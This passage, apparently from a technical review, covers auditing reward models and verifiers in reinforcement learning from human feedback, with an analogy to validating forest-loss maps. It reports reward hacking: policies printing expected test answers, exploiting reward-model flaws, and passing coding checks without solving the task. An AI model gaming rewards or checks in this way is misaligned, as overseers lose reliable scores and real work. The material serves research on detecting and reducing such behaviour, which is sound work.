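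$$P_{\text{new}}(e = 1 \mid h) = P_{\text{old}}(e = 1 \mid h)$$

Training may change how often the policy's responses fall in each stratum. But for the old labels to remain usable, it must not make misjudged responses more common within a stratum or introduce new kinds of response. Suppose the policy learns to write code that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers, which the old policy never did. No old label describes such a response, whatever stratum its score puts it in. Dividing B more finely would help only if someone had anticipated which difference between responses would matter.

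### Over-optimization

Researchers call this pattern reward over-optimization. The standard experiment, from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), avoids expensive human labels by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A smaller reward model learns to imitate the gold one, and the policy trains against the smaller one. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the smaller model's scores kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose and then fell (*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap grew predictably with the amount of optimization, and that the same problem occurs when developers use a reward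 model only to choose among finished responses.

The curve doesn't always have this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if every score is too high by the same amount, the errors do no harm. The damage depends on whether the errors favor particular kinds of behavior.

Such behavior can be rare before training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt. Two have a probability of 49 percent each, with true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2 percent and an acceptability of 0.4, but an irrelevant feature gives it the highest reward. A random sample of 100 answers would include the third answer about twice on average, and 13 percent of such samples would not include it at all. Under the KL-penalized optimum, the third answer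 becomes more common than the best one once its reward exceeds the best answer's by more than 3.2 times the penalty weight.

Collecting new preferences as the policy changes reduces the problem. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, a gold model with 7 billion parameters compared the answers, and a much smaller reward model learned from the comparisons before the policy trained again. Over-optimization decreased from round to round, especially when the reward model learned from the data of all rounds together. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and every design still had some over-optimization after four. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so large models may need a different number of rounds.

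*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows how quickly an audit can go out of date. It describes a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces the better-scoring ones. Between steps 15 and 45 of a planned 476, the average reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. The KL divergence from the starting model was still only about 0.007, so the KL penalty would have been tiny. In the final comparison, on 320 held-out questions, the trained model's accuracy was 43 percentage points lower than the original's. It got 141 questions wrong that the original had got right, and corrected only four of the original's errors. Its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

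### Why a benchmark cannot certify a fix

A developer who finds that a reward model overrates long answers might subtract a penalty for length and test the model again. Lamparth and colleagues describe three possible outcomes. The fix may work, training may exploit another irrelevant feature instead (which they call reward bias substitution), or the fix may overcorrect and lower the quality of the responses without moving the bias elsewhere. They prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish these outcomes, even if the true reward of every audited response is known.

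The proof uses a simplified world in which each response has three numbers, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone. The reward model adds up all three, and the fix removes length from the sum. On the audit distribution, the three numbers are independent and each follows the same bell curve, so every possible benchmark score, such as ranking accuracy or correlation with the true reward, has one fixed value.

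The proof uses four starting policies that differ only in how the length of their responses correlates with confidence and quality. For each one, it compares the result of training on the original reward model with the result of training on the fixed one. The fix changes a feature's average by −ρ/β, where ρ is the feature's correlation with length and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The results below are for β = 1.

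| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful fix |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, the starting policy's longer answers tend to be better, so rewarding length happened to raise quality. In the first row, longer answers tend to be worse, so removing the reward for length helps. The benchmark score can't reflect this difference, because it doesn't depend on the starting policy.

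Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another irrelevant feature as substitution, even a fall in confidence like the one in the third row. This seems too broad, since a fall in confidence might be welcome. But the proof would also work with a correlation of −0.5, and confidence would then rise.

The theorem assumes bounded rewards, features that don't duplicate one another, and training that reaches the best policy for a fixed β. It also proves only that such starting policies exist, so benchmarks may still be informative in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of up to 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-n selection (generating n responses and keeping the highest-scoring one) and up to 0.67 with the outcome of reinforcement learning. A developer could use such a benchmark to discard the worst reward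 models, but not to confirm that a particular fix has worked.

A companion theorem shows that sampling from the trained policies resolves the ambiguity. The developer trains one policy with the fix and one without, then identifies the outcome by comparing their average true reward and their average for each irrelevant feature. The proof is short because the paper defines the outcomes by these same averages. The guarantee covers only the features on the developer's list, so a bias that moved to an unlisted feature would go unnoticed. With finite samples, "no change" can only mean that any change was too small to distinguish from noise.

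### A length penalty that produced overconfidence

Lamparth and colleagues also observed substitution in real training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO for 600 steps against a publicly available reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each response's score for every 100 tokens it contained. They ran each setting with four random seeds, for twelve runs in total.

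| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but it also made the model's stated confidence less reliable, which a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed. The gap between confidence and accuracy on the trivia questions grew from 24 to 43 points. The chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72 to 65 percent. The runs without a penalty stayed close to the original model on all these measures, so the penalty caused the change.

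It is less certain that the bias moved from length to confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points, while confidence rose by only 4. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence after the change. Their explanation is that reward models tend to favor confident answers and that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and accuracy at the highest penalty varied a lot between seeds, with a 95 percent interval from 29 to 52 percent. It does show that a fix can achieve its stated aim while making the policy worse.

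A correction for length bias can also fail to reduce the bias among the responses being compared. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that estimates how reward depends on length across all prompts and subtracts the trend. They used five reward models, each choosing the best of 64 responses to every prompt. On a set of open-ended instructions, the correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled the responses to all prompts. But best-of-64 selection compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The chosen responses got worse for two of the reward models and better for two. Another published correction, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation, improved the chosen responses for four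 of the five models.

These checks are rare. Among 30 published works on correcting such biases, five found that true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others sampled from the resulting policy and found an improvement, but did not report the effect on a stated list of other features. The other 13 did not measure true quality after training.

### Importance weighting

The impossibility proof needs an audit distribution that differs from the starting policy's own responses, as a public benchmark does. A random sample from the starting policy's log does not have this problem, and a developer can sometimes use it to predict the trained policy's error rate. The method is importance weighting, which gives each labelled response a weight equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one:

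$$\hat p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x_i)}\; e_i$$

This version assumes a simple random sample and an unchanged mix of prompts. The developer has both models and can calculate both probabilities.

Reweighting by stratum is a coarse form of the same method. In the audit example, it gives every response in B a weight of 0.40/0.05 = 8. If the responses in B get worse, the correct weights average 4 for the good ones and 14 for the bad ones, and using them would lower the estimate to the true 68 percent. Both estimates use the same labels, so the extra information comes from the two policies' probabilities.

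Ackermann and colleagues use importance weights to retrain the reward model during reinforcement learning, without new labels. The weight for a pair of responses is the product of the two responses' ratios. They show that even unlimited comparisons from the old policy would produce a reward model suited to that policy, because a model that can't match human judgment everywhere will fit best on responses like those in its training data. Their method improved the final policy on a summarization task and a chatbot task.

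The estimate is unbiased if the old policy could have produced every response that the new one produces. Language models meet this condition in theory, because they give every possible text a probability above zero, but that probability can be so small that the estimate is useless in practice. Suppose the old policy exploits a flaw in the reward model once in 100,000 responses, the new policy does so in 20 percent of its responses, and the reward model misjudges the response every time. Each such response then has a weight of 20,000. In a sample of 600 old responses, there is a 99.4 percent chance that none contains the exploit, in which case the estimate misses 20 percentage points of error. If one does, it adds 20,000/600, or more than 3,300 percentage points, to the estimate. The average over many repeated samples would be correct, but any single estimate would be far off.

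Long responses make the weights more extreme, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new policy gives each of 200 tokens a probability only 5 percent higher than before, the weight of the response is about 17,000. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of their corrected reward model, and this bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. They also describe a common remedy, raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half reduces a weight of 17,000 to about 130. This reduces the variance of the estimate but biases it toward the old policy. That may be acceptable in training, where a better reward model is useful even if it is imperfect, but in an audit it brings back part of the bias that the weights were supposed to remove.

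Importance weighting is therefore most useful for small updates. Lamparth and colleagues likewise warn that it becomes unreliable when training concentrates the policy on responses the starting policy rarely gave, which is when an audit is most needed.

### Repeated validation of maps

Map makers also face changing populations. Many land-cover maps are now updated every year, and the highest validation stage in the CEOS protocol requires new accuracy figures with each release. Tyukavina and colleagues describe ways to reuse the earlier sample. Analysts keep the original sample sites, add temporary sites where the new map shows change, and recalculate every site's selection probability. They then use estimators that don't require the strata to match the new map's classes.

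The old reference labels may be out of date, but revisiting every site is expensive. One solution is to run a change-detection algorithm on satellite images of the sample sites and have interpreters recheck the sites where it finds a likely change. Interpreters also recheck a random subset of the other sites to learn what the algorithm misses. Tyukavina and colleagues still recommend revisiting all the sites after a set period, such as five years.

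Near-real-time maps are more like a policy in training. They issue alerts about events such as illegal logging, and they may add or withdraw alerts with each new image. The protocol's preliminary advice is to assess all the alerts from a period such as a year, rather than the map at one moment, and to report how long after each event the alert came. Audits of a training run also detect changes after a delay. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy fell by 17 points in 30 steps, so an audit every 100 steps might not have detected the fall until long after it began.

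### Did Europe's forest harvest jump after 2015?

A dispute among forest researchers shows the risk of reading a trend from a map without checking whether its error rates have changed. In 2020, Ceccherini and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in *Nature* that forest harvesting in the European Union had risen abruptly. They used Global Forest Change, a map of tree loss made from Landsat satellite images. *Quantifying forest change in the European Union* (Wernick, Ciais and colleagues, 2021) gives the reported increases as 43 percent in harvested area and 69 percent in harvested biomass between 2010–2015 and 2016–2018. The report appeared while EU institutions were debating a new forest strategy, and it suggested that EU bioenergy and bioeconomy policies had encouraged the increase.

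The map's makers had warned in 2015 that the images they had added from a newer satellite, Landsat 8, might reveal forest disturbance more sensitively, which would make losses mapped before and after the addition incomparable. Such a change can create a trend by itself. If loggers cut 100 square kilometers every year and the map detects half of it at first and 70 percent later, the mapped harvest rises by 40 percent.

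*Harvested area did not increase abruptly* (Breidenbach, Ellison and colleagues, 2022) tested this with more than 120,000 field observations from the national forest inventories of Finland and Sweden. It concluded that the map's ability to detect harvests increased abruptly after 2015, but the harvested area did not. The detected area of final fellings, in which loggers clear a mature stand, was fairly stable. The increase on the map came largely from thinnings, in which loggers remove only some of the trees. The map missed many thinnings before 2015 and detected more of them afterwards.

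Ceccherini and colleagues defended their work against earlier critics in *Reply to Wernick, I. K. et al.; Palahí, M. et al* (2021), where they used a labelled sample to correct for inconsistencies in the map. According to Breidenbach, Ellison and colleagues, who answered a further reply, the correction used aerial photographs to identify harvests but a Landsat mosaic to date them. They objected that clouds can make the date wrong and that nobody should use Landsat data to validate a Landsat product. Breidenbach and colleagues' own dates were not fully independent of the map either. Inventory teams visit a plot only every five years, so where the map showed a loss, Breidenbach and colleagues adopted the map's year. They argue that this could only make the map look more accurate.

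Ceccherini and colleagues also complained that the inventories had not stratified their plots by harvest class in advance. Breidenbach and colleagues correctly answered that stratification makes a sample more efficient but isn't required for a valid one. But their results cover only two countries and don't give a figure for Europe. Bangor University's *Is forest harvesting increasing in Europe?*, a summary of a critique by 30 scientists from 13 countries, says that harvesting did increase, but by less than the original study reported.

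The mapped harvest and a policy's average reward can both rise when only the errors have changed. The errors changed in Finland and Sweden because the map's sensitivity changed, but in reinforcement learning a change in the policy can be enough, even if the reward model stays the same. In both cases, error rates from an earlier period don't apply to the later one.

The two cases differ in what causes the change. Nobody chose which trees to thin in order to affect the map, so its errors were no more likely to grow where they would make someone look good. Training selects for high scores, so mistakes that raise the score are the most likely to spread. Illegal loggers who learned to work under cloud cover would be a closer match, but even they could not try thousands of variations a day and keep the ones that escaped detection. A team can also return to the same trees in the field plots. An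 old response keeps its label, but the new policy may never give that response again.

### What a repeated audit requires

Each checkpoint, or saved version of the policy, produces a new population of responses and needs a fresh sample. The developer freezes the checkpoint, has it respond to a random sample of prompts, scores the responses to find the new stratum weights, and draws new responses from every stratum for labelling. The old error rates can help the developer decide how many responses to label in each stratum, but they should not be included in the new estimate.

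The prompts can serve the same purpose as permanent field plots. If every checkpoint answers the same randomly chosen prompts, differences in prompt difficulty partly cancel out, so the developer can measure a change in the error rate more precisely. The prompts have to stay out of training, since the policy could otherwise improve on them without improving on other prompts.

Checking whether one suspicious stratum has changed takes few labels. If B was 60 percent good in the original 200 labels and is now 30 percent good, 50 new labels from B would typically show a difference of about four standard errors. The new labels would show that the old overall figure was out of date, though they would not give a precise replacement.

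A training run can produce hundreds of checkpoints, too many to label each one thoroughly. The geographers' mixture of targeted and random revisits suits this problem. The developer can automatically track the stratum weights, response length and stated confidence of every checkpoint, and label a sample of a checkpoint's responses when one of these measures changes sharply. Some randomly chosen checkpoints need labels as well, because the share of good responses in B can fall from 60 to 30 percent without any change in B's weight. A developer who stores every response scored during training can also treat the whole run as one population, with each block of steps as a stratum, and estimate the reward model's error rate on the responses that shaped the policy.

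Best-of-n selection needs its own sample, even though it leaves the policy unchanged. In the original audit, 5 percent of responses fell in B. If every prompt is equally likely to produce such responses, the best of 16 responses comes from B 56 percent of the time, and the best of 64 comes from B 96 percent of the time. The best of 64 typically scores in the top 1 or 2 percent, so even B's accuracy of 60 percent may not apply to it. The developer should therefore generate n responses to each of a random set of prompts, select the highest-scoring response to each, and have people label a random sample of the selected responses. Generating the extra responses takes computing time but requires no additional labels.

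Such a sample is also useful before any training, because it shows how the reward model behaves when responses are strongly selected for high scores. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model this way, or with a short training run, on at least two starting policies from different model families. Picking the single top response only roughly imitates training with a KL penalty. Choosing among the n responses at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(r/β), comes closer and converges to the ideal trained policy as n grows. Real training may not reach that ideal, and it can produce behavior that the starting policy would almost never show in n attempts, so the trained policy still needs its own audit.

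## What the error estimate can be used for

Premise 7 requires that someone would act differently if they knew the error rate. A developer with a sound estimate for the right policy could use it to choose a reward model, compare policies or correct a policy during training. All three decisions depend on the reward model's errors, but the overall error rate alone is often a poor guide for making them.

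### Choosing a reward model

Picking the reward model with the fewest errors works well when the developer only wants to select the best of several finished responses. *RewardBench 2* tested this with 113 reward models. A language model wrote 16 responses to each question from seven public tests, including mathematics, coding and factual recall. Each reward model scored the responses, and the researchers graded the response it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with these grades.

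The rule was less reliable for reinforcement learning. The researchers used PPO, a standard algorithm, to train the same language model against 17 of the reward models. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Training against reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 could raise that average to about 60, so a gap of almost 19 points made little difference. Other reward models did much worse because they were built from a different base model than the language model or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Some of these had the highest benchmark scores but often failed to improve the language model. The researchers advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

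An audit on the policy's own responses should reveal part of this mismatch, which a general benchmark misses. But even perfect accuracy on those responses would not guarantee good training, because accuracy measures only the order of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gaps between scores matter too. Suppose a reward model with scores between −1 and 1 ranks every response correctly. It gives −1 to gibberish that the policy never writes, and between 0.50 and 0.51 to everything the policy does write. The policy's good and bad responses then earn nearly the same reward, so training has almost no signal for improving the policy.

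The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores among a policy's responses to one prompt, averaged over the prompts. Razin and colleagues prove that the time training needs to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The proof covers an idealized form of training with exact gradients and very small steps.

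They also tested the idea on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the source of true rewards. They trained several weaker reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy and from a public dataset. They made one more by compressing the gaps between the true rewards without changing the order of the rewards.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
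|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True rewards with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed model was perfectly accurate, but the policy improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate models. Across the reward models, the improvement in true reward after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The second correlation is negative largely because of the compressed model, which the researchers built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the improvement, at 0.94.

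High variance alone doesn't make a reward model good for training either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Training against it raised the scores it gave more than training against the others raised theirs, but without a matching rise in the true reward. The best reward model also differed from policy to policy.

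Developers can measure reward variance without labels by having the reward model score several responses to each prompt, so they can report it alongside the audited error rate with almost no extra work. To compare the variance of different reward models, they first have to put the scores on the same scale, because doubling every score quadruples the variance. They can ignore the variance for best-of-n selection, since Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there.

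In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) also measured more than accuracy. They altered prompts and responses in ways that should not change which response is better, such as by adding typing errors or replacing words with synonyms, and measured how far each reward model's confidence in the better response fell. This confidence is the Bradley–Terry probability, so it can drop from 88 to 60 percent without any change in accuracy.

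For each of ten reward models, they trained one policy under normal conditions and another with the alterations, and had GPT-5 compare the two. The change in a reward model's accuracy did not significantly predict how often the second policy won (rank correlation −0.26, p = 0.47). The loss of confidence predicted it much better, with a correlation of −0.88.

Ten reward models are too few to conclude that accuracy is irrelevant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of −0.26 runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.4, so the true relationship could be strong. Zang and colleagues also chose five reward models with low scores on their own measure of risk and five with high scores. Leaving out models with intermediate scores tends to make a correlation look stronger, so −0.88 may overstate the correlation for their measure.

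### How one error can ruin a policy

Developers use reward models to train good policies. The usual measure of failure is regret, the gap in average true reward between the best possible policy and the one that training produces. Low error in the reward model does not guarantee low regret, because training can make the policy produce more of the rare cases that the reward model scores wrongly.

Suppose a policy has 100 possible responses to a prompt, half good and half bad, and gives each with a probability of 1 percent. The reward model gives every good response a score of 1 and every bad one a score of 0, except for one bad response that gets 3. With a cutoff of 0.5, the reward model correctly classifies 99 percent of the policy's responses. If the developer trains the policy without a KL penalty, the policy will end up giving the overrated response every time, and the reward model's accuracy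 on the trained policy's responses will be zero.

A KL penalty limits the damage. The table applies the earlier formula for the best policy under a penalty of weight β.

| Penalty weight β | Good responses | The overrated response | Good responses if the reward model made no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 66% | 10% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 49% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 98% | 98% |

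The policy improves despite the error when the penalty is strong, but becomes far worse than it was before training when the penalty is weak. With the same weak penalty, a reward model without the error would have made the policy nearly perfect. An audit before training would find the same 1 percent error rate whether the penalty was strong or weak.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves general results about this mismatch between error and regret. A sufficiently low average error does guarantee low regret, but for any fixed error rate above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model meets that rate and still leads to a bad policy. Similar problems remain when training includes a KL penalty. How low the error must be depends on how rarely the original policy gives the responses that training will favor. If the overrated response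 had a probability of one in a million, the measured error rate would be almost zero, but training without the penalty would still eventually find that response.

Another approach is to measure the distance between the learned reward and the true one. Gleave and colleagues proposed such a measure, called EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first removes differences that can't affect which policy is best. When each prompt gets a single response, this means subtracting the prompt's average score from the scores of all its responses. The distance then depends on the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted scores:

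$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. The earlier reward model that scored arithmetic answers 1 or −1 and poems 6 or 4 would have a distance of 0 from a true reward of 1 for good work and −1 for bad. EPIC therefore doesn't require a cutoff.

EPIC also accounts for the size of an error. In the example with 100 responses, the distance is 0.28. If the overrated response had scored 1 instead of 3, accuracy would still be 99 percent, but the distance would be only 0.10. However, the distance depends on which responses go into the correlation, and an extremely rare one hardly affects it. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret that is proportional to the distance, but the limit also grows with how much more often a response appears under the trained policy than in the data, which is hard to know before training.

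These results make an audit more useful for rejecting a reward model than for approving one. If 40 percent of the model's top-scoring responses are bad, a developer has a good reason not to train against it. Even if only 1 percent are bad, the developer needs to do a short training run to check whether bad responses become more common.

### Comparing policies

After training two policies, a developer may want to know which is better. The reward model's average scores can be badly wrong and still put the policies in the right order. Let R be a policy's average predicted reward, Q its true average quality, and e = R − Q the average amount by which the reward model overrates it. For two policies π and μ,

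$$Q(\pi) - Q(\mu) = [R(\pi) - R(\mu)] - [e(\pi) - e(\mu)]$$

When comparing two policies, only the difference between the reward model's errors on them matters. If the model accepts 80 percent of one policy's responses and 77 percent of the other's, and overstates both by 15 points, the true figures are 65 and 62 percent, so the predicted lead of 3 points is correct.

Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, work out this idea for learned simulators of an environment, whose errors include those of a learned reward. They also bound the cost of picking the policy with the highest predicted reward. The chosen policy has at least as high a prediction as the truly best one, so the equation gives

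$$Q(\text{best}) - Q(\text{chosen}) \le e(\text{chosen}) - e(\text{best})$$

If the reward model overrates the chosen policy by 16 points and the best policy by 13, the chosen policy is at most 3 points worse than the best one. The usual bound adds the two errors, which gives 29 points.

The errors don't always cancel, even when the same reward model scores both policies. The model makes the same error on a given response whichever policy wrote it, but one policy may give that response much more often. In the earlier example of a policy trained against its reward model, the acceptance rate rose from 75 to 80 percent while the share of good responses fell from 72 to 64 percent. The error grew from 3 points to 16, so the predicted change was a gain of 5 points when the real change was a loss of 8. Cancellation is therefore more plausible between two similar policies than between a policy and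 the version trained against the reward model.

Ariq and Ahmad tested how well a learned simulator ranks policies, using 45 policies on each of two simulated walking and running tasks. The simulator put about 98 percent of the pairs in the right order on one task and 90 percent on the other. Choosing the single best policy was harder. On the second task, the average loss from picking the policy with the highest prediction rose by three-quarters when the number of candidates grew from 8 to 32, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a policy whose predicted performance is far too high. When the researchers trained ten policies from each task further against the fixed simulator, the policies' real performance fell on average.

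They also tried starting the two policies being compared from the same conditions, hoping that shared errors would make each real trial more informative. This barely helped, because the policies soon took different paths. Reusing the same prompts for every checkpoint may work better for short answers, which leave less room to diverge. For an agent that takes hundreds of steps, a developer should check how much precision the pairing adds before relying on it to reduce labeling.

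The safest comparison uses a random sample of labelled responses from each policy. A developer needs about 530 labels per policy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 72 to 64 percent good responses. Detecting a rise from 72 to 74 percent with the same probability takes about 7,700 per policy. Sampling by score can reduce these numbers, and a developer who needs only a decision may be able to stop labelling early.

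*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents a method for deciding whether an update improved a model, made it worse or changed its accuracy by less than a set tolerance. People label one prompt at a time and stop when the evidence is strong enough. Repeatedly applying an ordinary significance test would produce too many false alarms, so the method instead tracks an imaginary bettor who starts with one unit of money and wagers against a hypothesis, such as "the update did not help". If the hypothesis is true, the bettor can't expect to make a profit, so a large gain is strong evidence against it. The chance of a wrong decision stays below the chosen limit no matter when labelling stops.

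The best prompts to label for this purpose may differ from those that Neyman allocation selects. Suppose an automatic judge assigns a 99 percent probability that only the new version answers a prompt correctly, and a 1 percent probability that only the old version does. Neyman's rule would label this prompt a fifth as often as one where the judge assigns 50 percent to each outcome. But if the judge is wrong, the rare label counts heavily against the update. The bettor could lose everything on it, so all the bets have to stay small and the evidence builds slowly.

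Zhou and colleagues therefore set a minimum labelling rate for each prompt, in proportion to how far the result could fall below the judge's prediction. This minimum is almost twice as high for the confident prediction as for the evenly split one. In their tests on simulated data and two public datasets, the method needed fewer labels than the alternatives. Neyman allocation needed more labels when the judge's accuracy was raised from 93.3 to 99.9 percent. So an allocation that gives the most precise estimate for a fixed budget can be a slow way to reach a decision.

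### Why training needs outside labels

An error estimate could also guide training while it is under way. Developers already collect a great deal of information from a training run, including every prompt, response, reward and update. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that this record alone can't reveal whether a verifier is accepting errors. ("RLVR" is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward.)

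The proof compares two possible standards of correctness. Every response that the verifier accepts is right under the first standard, but some are wrong under the second. The verifier's rewards do not depend on which standard is true. If training starts from the same policy with the same random numbers, the first response, reward and update will therefore be identical in both cases, and so will all the later ones. A monitor that uses only the record of these responses, rewards and updates must then raise an alarm equally often in both cases. If it raises an alarm 30 percent of the time when there are errors, it also does so 30 percent of the time when there are none.

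By similar reasoning, even if the developer knows that some accepted responses are wrong, the record doesn't guarantee a better than even chance of classifying a given one correctly. No adjustment based only on the record is certain to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct responses, because an update that helps under one standard of correctness does harm under another that swaps the right and wrong responses. This includes the KL penalty, which depends only on the policy and not on which responses are correct.

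Monitoring is still useful despite the theorem, because a developer who knows something about the task can rule out many of the possible standards, for instance by recognizing that a program ignores its input. This knowledge, like an expert's label, comes from outside the record. Without such outside information, rising rewards are equally compatible with a policy that is getting better and one that is getting worse.

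Moya and colleagues also show why estimating the error rate before training can be useful. In a simple artificial task, they varied the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start. When 10 percent were wrong, training made correct responses more common. At 30 percent, correct responses first increased and then declined, and at 50 percent they declined from the beginning. These percentages apply only to that task, but they illustrate how the initial error rate could affect the decision to train at all.

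Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted responses and use the labelled errors to adjust each update so that the policy makes such errors less often. Weighting each error by the inverse of its chance of being audited gives an unbiased estimate of the change needed. The method then removes the part of that change that would slow the rise in the verifier's acceptance rate. Ideally, correct responses replace the errors and the policy keeps passing the check.

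In one experiment, a small language model transformed strings of digits, and the verifier checked only part of each answer. Ordinary training raised the acceptance rate to 99.4 percent but left only 2.2 percent of the answers correct. Auditing every accepted response raised the share of correct answers to 97.2 percent, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2 percent. The task was much simpler than real work, and the audits were always right. Moya and colleagues warn that when responses have a small chance of being audited, the estimated change can be so noisy that an individual update fails to discourage errors.

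### Measuring errors and reducing them

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied how to allocate a limited number of audits during training. In their two programming environments, LeetCode and Countdown-Code, the policy had already learned to pass the basic check without solving the task, and did so in about a quarter of its responses at the start. A stronger check could identify these accepted errors, but the researchers used it on only about 30 percent of accepted responses during training.

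They trained with GRPO, which rewards a response relative to the group of responses to the same prompt. GRPO therefore reinforces an accepted error most strongly when all the other responses in its group are rejected. In a group of 16, the reinforcement is then about four times as strong as when eight responses are accepted, and 15 times as strong as when all but one are accepted. For this reason, the targeted design is to audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest accepted responses.

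It also penalizes detected errors. In Countdown-Code, an accepted response earns 1.2 and an ordinary failure 0.2. If a group has one accepted error and three failures, lowering the error's reward to 0.2 makes all four rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Lowering it to −0.8 puts the error as far below the failures as it was above them, so the algorithm discourages the error as strongly as it would have reinforced it.

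On LeetCode, the targeted design reduced accepted errors to almost zero within about ten training steps in all three runs. Auditing groups in random order, with the same penalty and the same rule for setting the budget, left errors in 36 to 52 percent of responses at the end of training. The targeted design also used about half as many labels, because the budget shrank as the errors disappeared.

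In Countdown-Code, the researchers compared it with an unbiased alternative. This design audited each accepted response with a probability of 28 percent and gave detected errors a much larger penalty to make up for those it missed. Their reward was

$$1.2 + \frac{-0.8 - 1.2}{0.28} \approx -5.94$$

An accepted error therefore had a 72 percent chance of keeping its reward of 1.2 and a 28 percent chance of getting −5.94. Its average reward was −0.8, the same as if every error had been caught. This approach brought accepted errors below 1 percent, as the targeted design did, but the share of new problems that the resulting policies solved correctly was 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower.

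| Design in Countdown-Code | Accuracy on new problems, compared with the targeted design | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Audit every accepted response | 2.2 points lower to 2.1 points higher | 3 |
| Unbiased, separate responses | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower | 3 |
| Unbiased, whole groups at random | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower | 3 |
| Unbiased, groups with few accepted responses more often | 1.2 points lower | 1 |

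The full audit did about as well as the targeted design, so aiming for the same average update as a full audit can't explain the loss. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the randomness of the individual updates and to how the designs distributed their audits. Changing that distribution recovered most of the loss, but they tested this only once and have not identified which part of the randomness causes the loss. The loss appeared in only one of the two environments. In the other, LeetCode, the unbiased design with whole groups did about as well as the targeted one, but accuracy changed so little under any design that the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

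The best design for measuring errors is therefore not necessarily the best for reducing them. An estimate is calculated once, after all the labels are in, so large positive and negative deviations can cancel. Training changes the policy after every batch, and the changed policy produces the later responses, so a few very large penalties can do damage before the deviations average out. Some bias may be acceptable if it makes the updates steadier.

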